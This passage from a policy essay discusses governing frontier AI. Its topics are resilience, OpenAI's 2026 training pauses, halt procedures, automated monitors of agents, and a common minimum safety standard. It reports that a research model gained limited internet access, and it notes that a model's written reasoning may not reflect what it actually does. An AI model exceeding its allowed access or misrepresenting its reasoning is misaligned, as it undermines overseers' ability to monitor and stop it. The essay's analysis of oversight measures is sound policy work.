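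Resilience suits a world of many developers because it doesn't depend on which of them makes a mistake. If hospitals keep offline copies of patients' records, they can recover from an attack whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Resilience also protects people against dangers that nobody foresaw. It leaves schools, hospitals, local governments and everyone else who has to live with AI free to adopt it at different speeds and for different purposes.

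Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended tasks. The evidence from inside the companies partly supports them. Much of what METR examined at Anthropic consisted of tasks with clear answers, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents did in August.

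The same evidence shows how quickly an organisation can change when it wants to. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of agents. By mid-August that use had risen to more than $600 a day, and by October to $2,400. AI is unusually easy to introduce at an AI company, because the staff understand the technology and can rebuild their own tools, so a hospital will take longer. But if AI research speeds up and hospitals do not, they will have to defend themselves against models that improve much faster than their defences.

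Resilience would therefore fail against harms that spread faster than people can respond, such as a new pathogen or an attack on a software flaw that users have not had time to fix. Funding for resilience also tends to be vulnerable to cuts in years without a crisis, when spare hospital beds and backup systems look wasteful. A government could reduce both problems by focusing on defences that work against many threats and are in place beforehand, such as clean indoor air.

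### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Then, from 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

The second pause is over. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, with evidence that reviewers can examine.

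Someone still has to decide to stop a run. Under procedures that Fortune described in August, an automatic monitor was to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they couldn't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to stop the run. The monitors also rely partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and research at Anthropic and elsewhere suggests that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing.

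OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop and start again. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost was low. Eleven days is a short time even in this industry, and OpenAI was still a leading company afterwards. But the option to stop belonged to OpenAI alone. If one of ten developers pauses and the other nine carry on, the chance that somebody takes a dangerous step falls only from 40 to 37 percent. A longer pause would have a higher control cost, and a company with strong rivals would be reluctant to begin one.

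OpenAI's September post also includes an unusually direct test of the claim that precaution steers innovation. On 7 August, the company restricted where researchers could run a new model called Astra because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power researchers gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2 percent, while other models received 17.2 percent more, making up for about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of this computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

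So the restriction redirected research but barely reduced it, as Stirling would predict. The substitutes were ready, and the researchers could move computing power between projects within days. But this was one week at one company, and the computing power moved to OpenAI's other models, not to a different kind of AI. The total amount of computing also doesn't show whether the new experiments were as useful as the old ones. And if researchers have equally risky uses for the spare computing power, restricting one model will achieve little.

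OpenAI's commitments are only partly voluntary. Its safety policy requires it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical level of risk until suitable safeguards exist. Fortune pointed out in July that the company wrote this policy itself, but that the European Union's AI Act requires frontier developers to have one. Such a law can make a company keep a policy without ensuring that the policy is strict.

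### A common minimum

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to want stronger rules than their companies can create alone. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI. One way to combine such rules with pluralism is to require every developer to meet the same minimum safety standard but otherwise let each choose its own direction.

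A minimum standard might require developers to isolate dangerous tests, monitor their agents, report incidents and be able to stop a model quickly. Reuters reported that Anthropic already screens every action of the agents on its main internal platform, where about 30,000 work at any one time. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A rule could require all frontier developers to do something similar, whether they build office assistants, medical tools or systems that only answer questions.

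The table shows how much various measures would help in the example of ten developers. It is based on a guess that the minimum reduces a developer's chance of taking the dangerous step from 5 percent to 1 percent.

| Situation | Chance that at least one developer takes the step |
|---|---|
| No common measures | 40% |
| One developer pauses | 37% |
| All ten follow the minimum | 10% |
| Nine follow the minimum and one ignores it | 13% |
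| No minimum, but a developer needs one other to agree | 9% |

Most of the benefit remains if one developer refuses to take part, so a country can act before the whole world agrees. But that developer then accounts for more than a third of the remaining danger. Winter and Bullock note that an industry group could write excellent standards and still have no power over a company that ignored them. A government can compel companies in its own territory but has to negotiate over those elsewhere.

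The rules could also favour the path now in the lead. A law that required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning would suit today's language models, but might exclude a safer design that doesn't reason in words. A better law would require a result, such as the ability to detect and stop unauthorised access, and let developers show how they achieve it. That kind of law takes more expertise to enforce, so a common minimum would depend on the inspectors that Winter and Bullock want governments to hire.

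eWeek reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power the company needs during development, and warns that this will make it harder for newcomers to build frontier models. Small developers can bear a cost that rises with computing power more easily than a fixed cost, such as a permanent team of auditors. Governments could keep fixed costs down by testing models at public expense and exempting systems clearly too weak to be dangerous.

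A single standard can become a shared weakness. If all ten developers rely on the same test and it misses a dangerous ability, all ten may release models that have it. Regulators could require the same level of safety but have several independent teams check it by different methods, and treat a warning from any of them as a reason to investigate. This would produce more false alarms. It would also reverse the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic team would decide how often developers had to stop and explain themselves.
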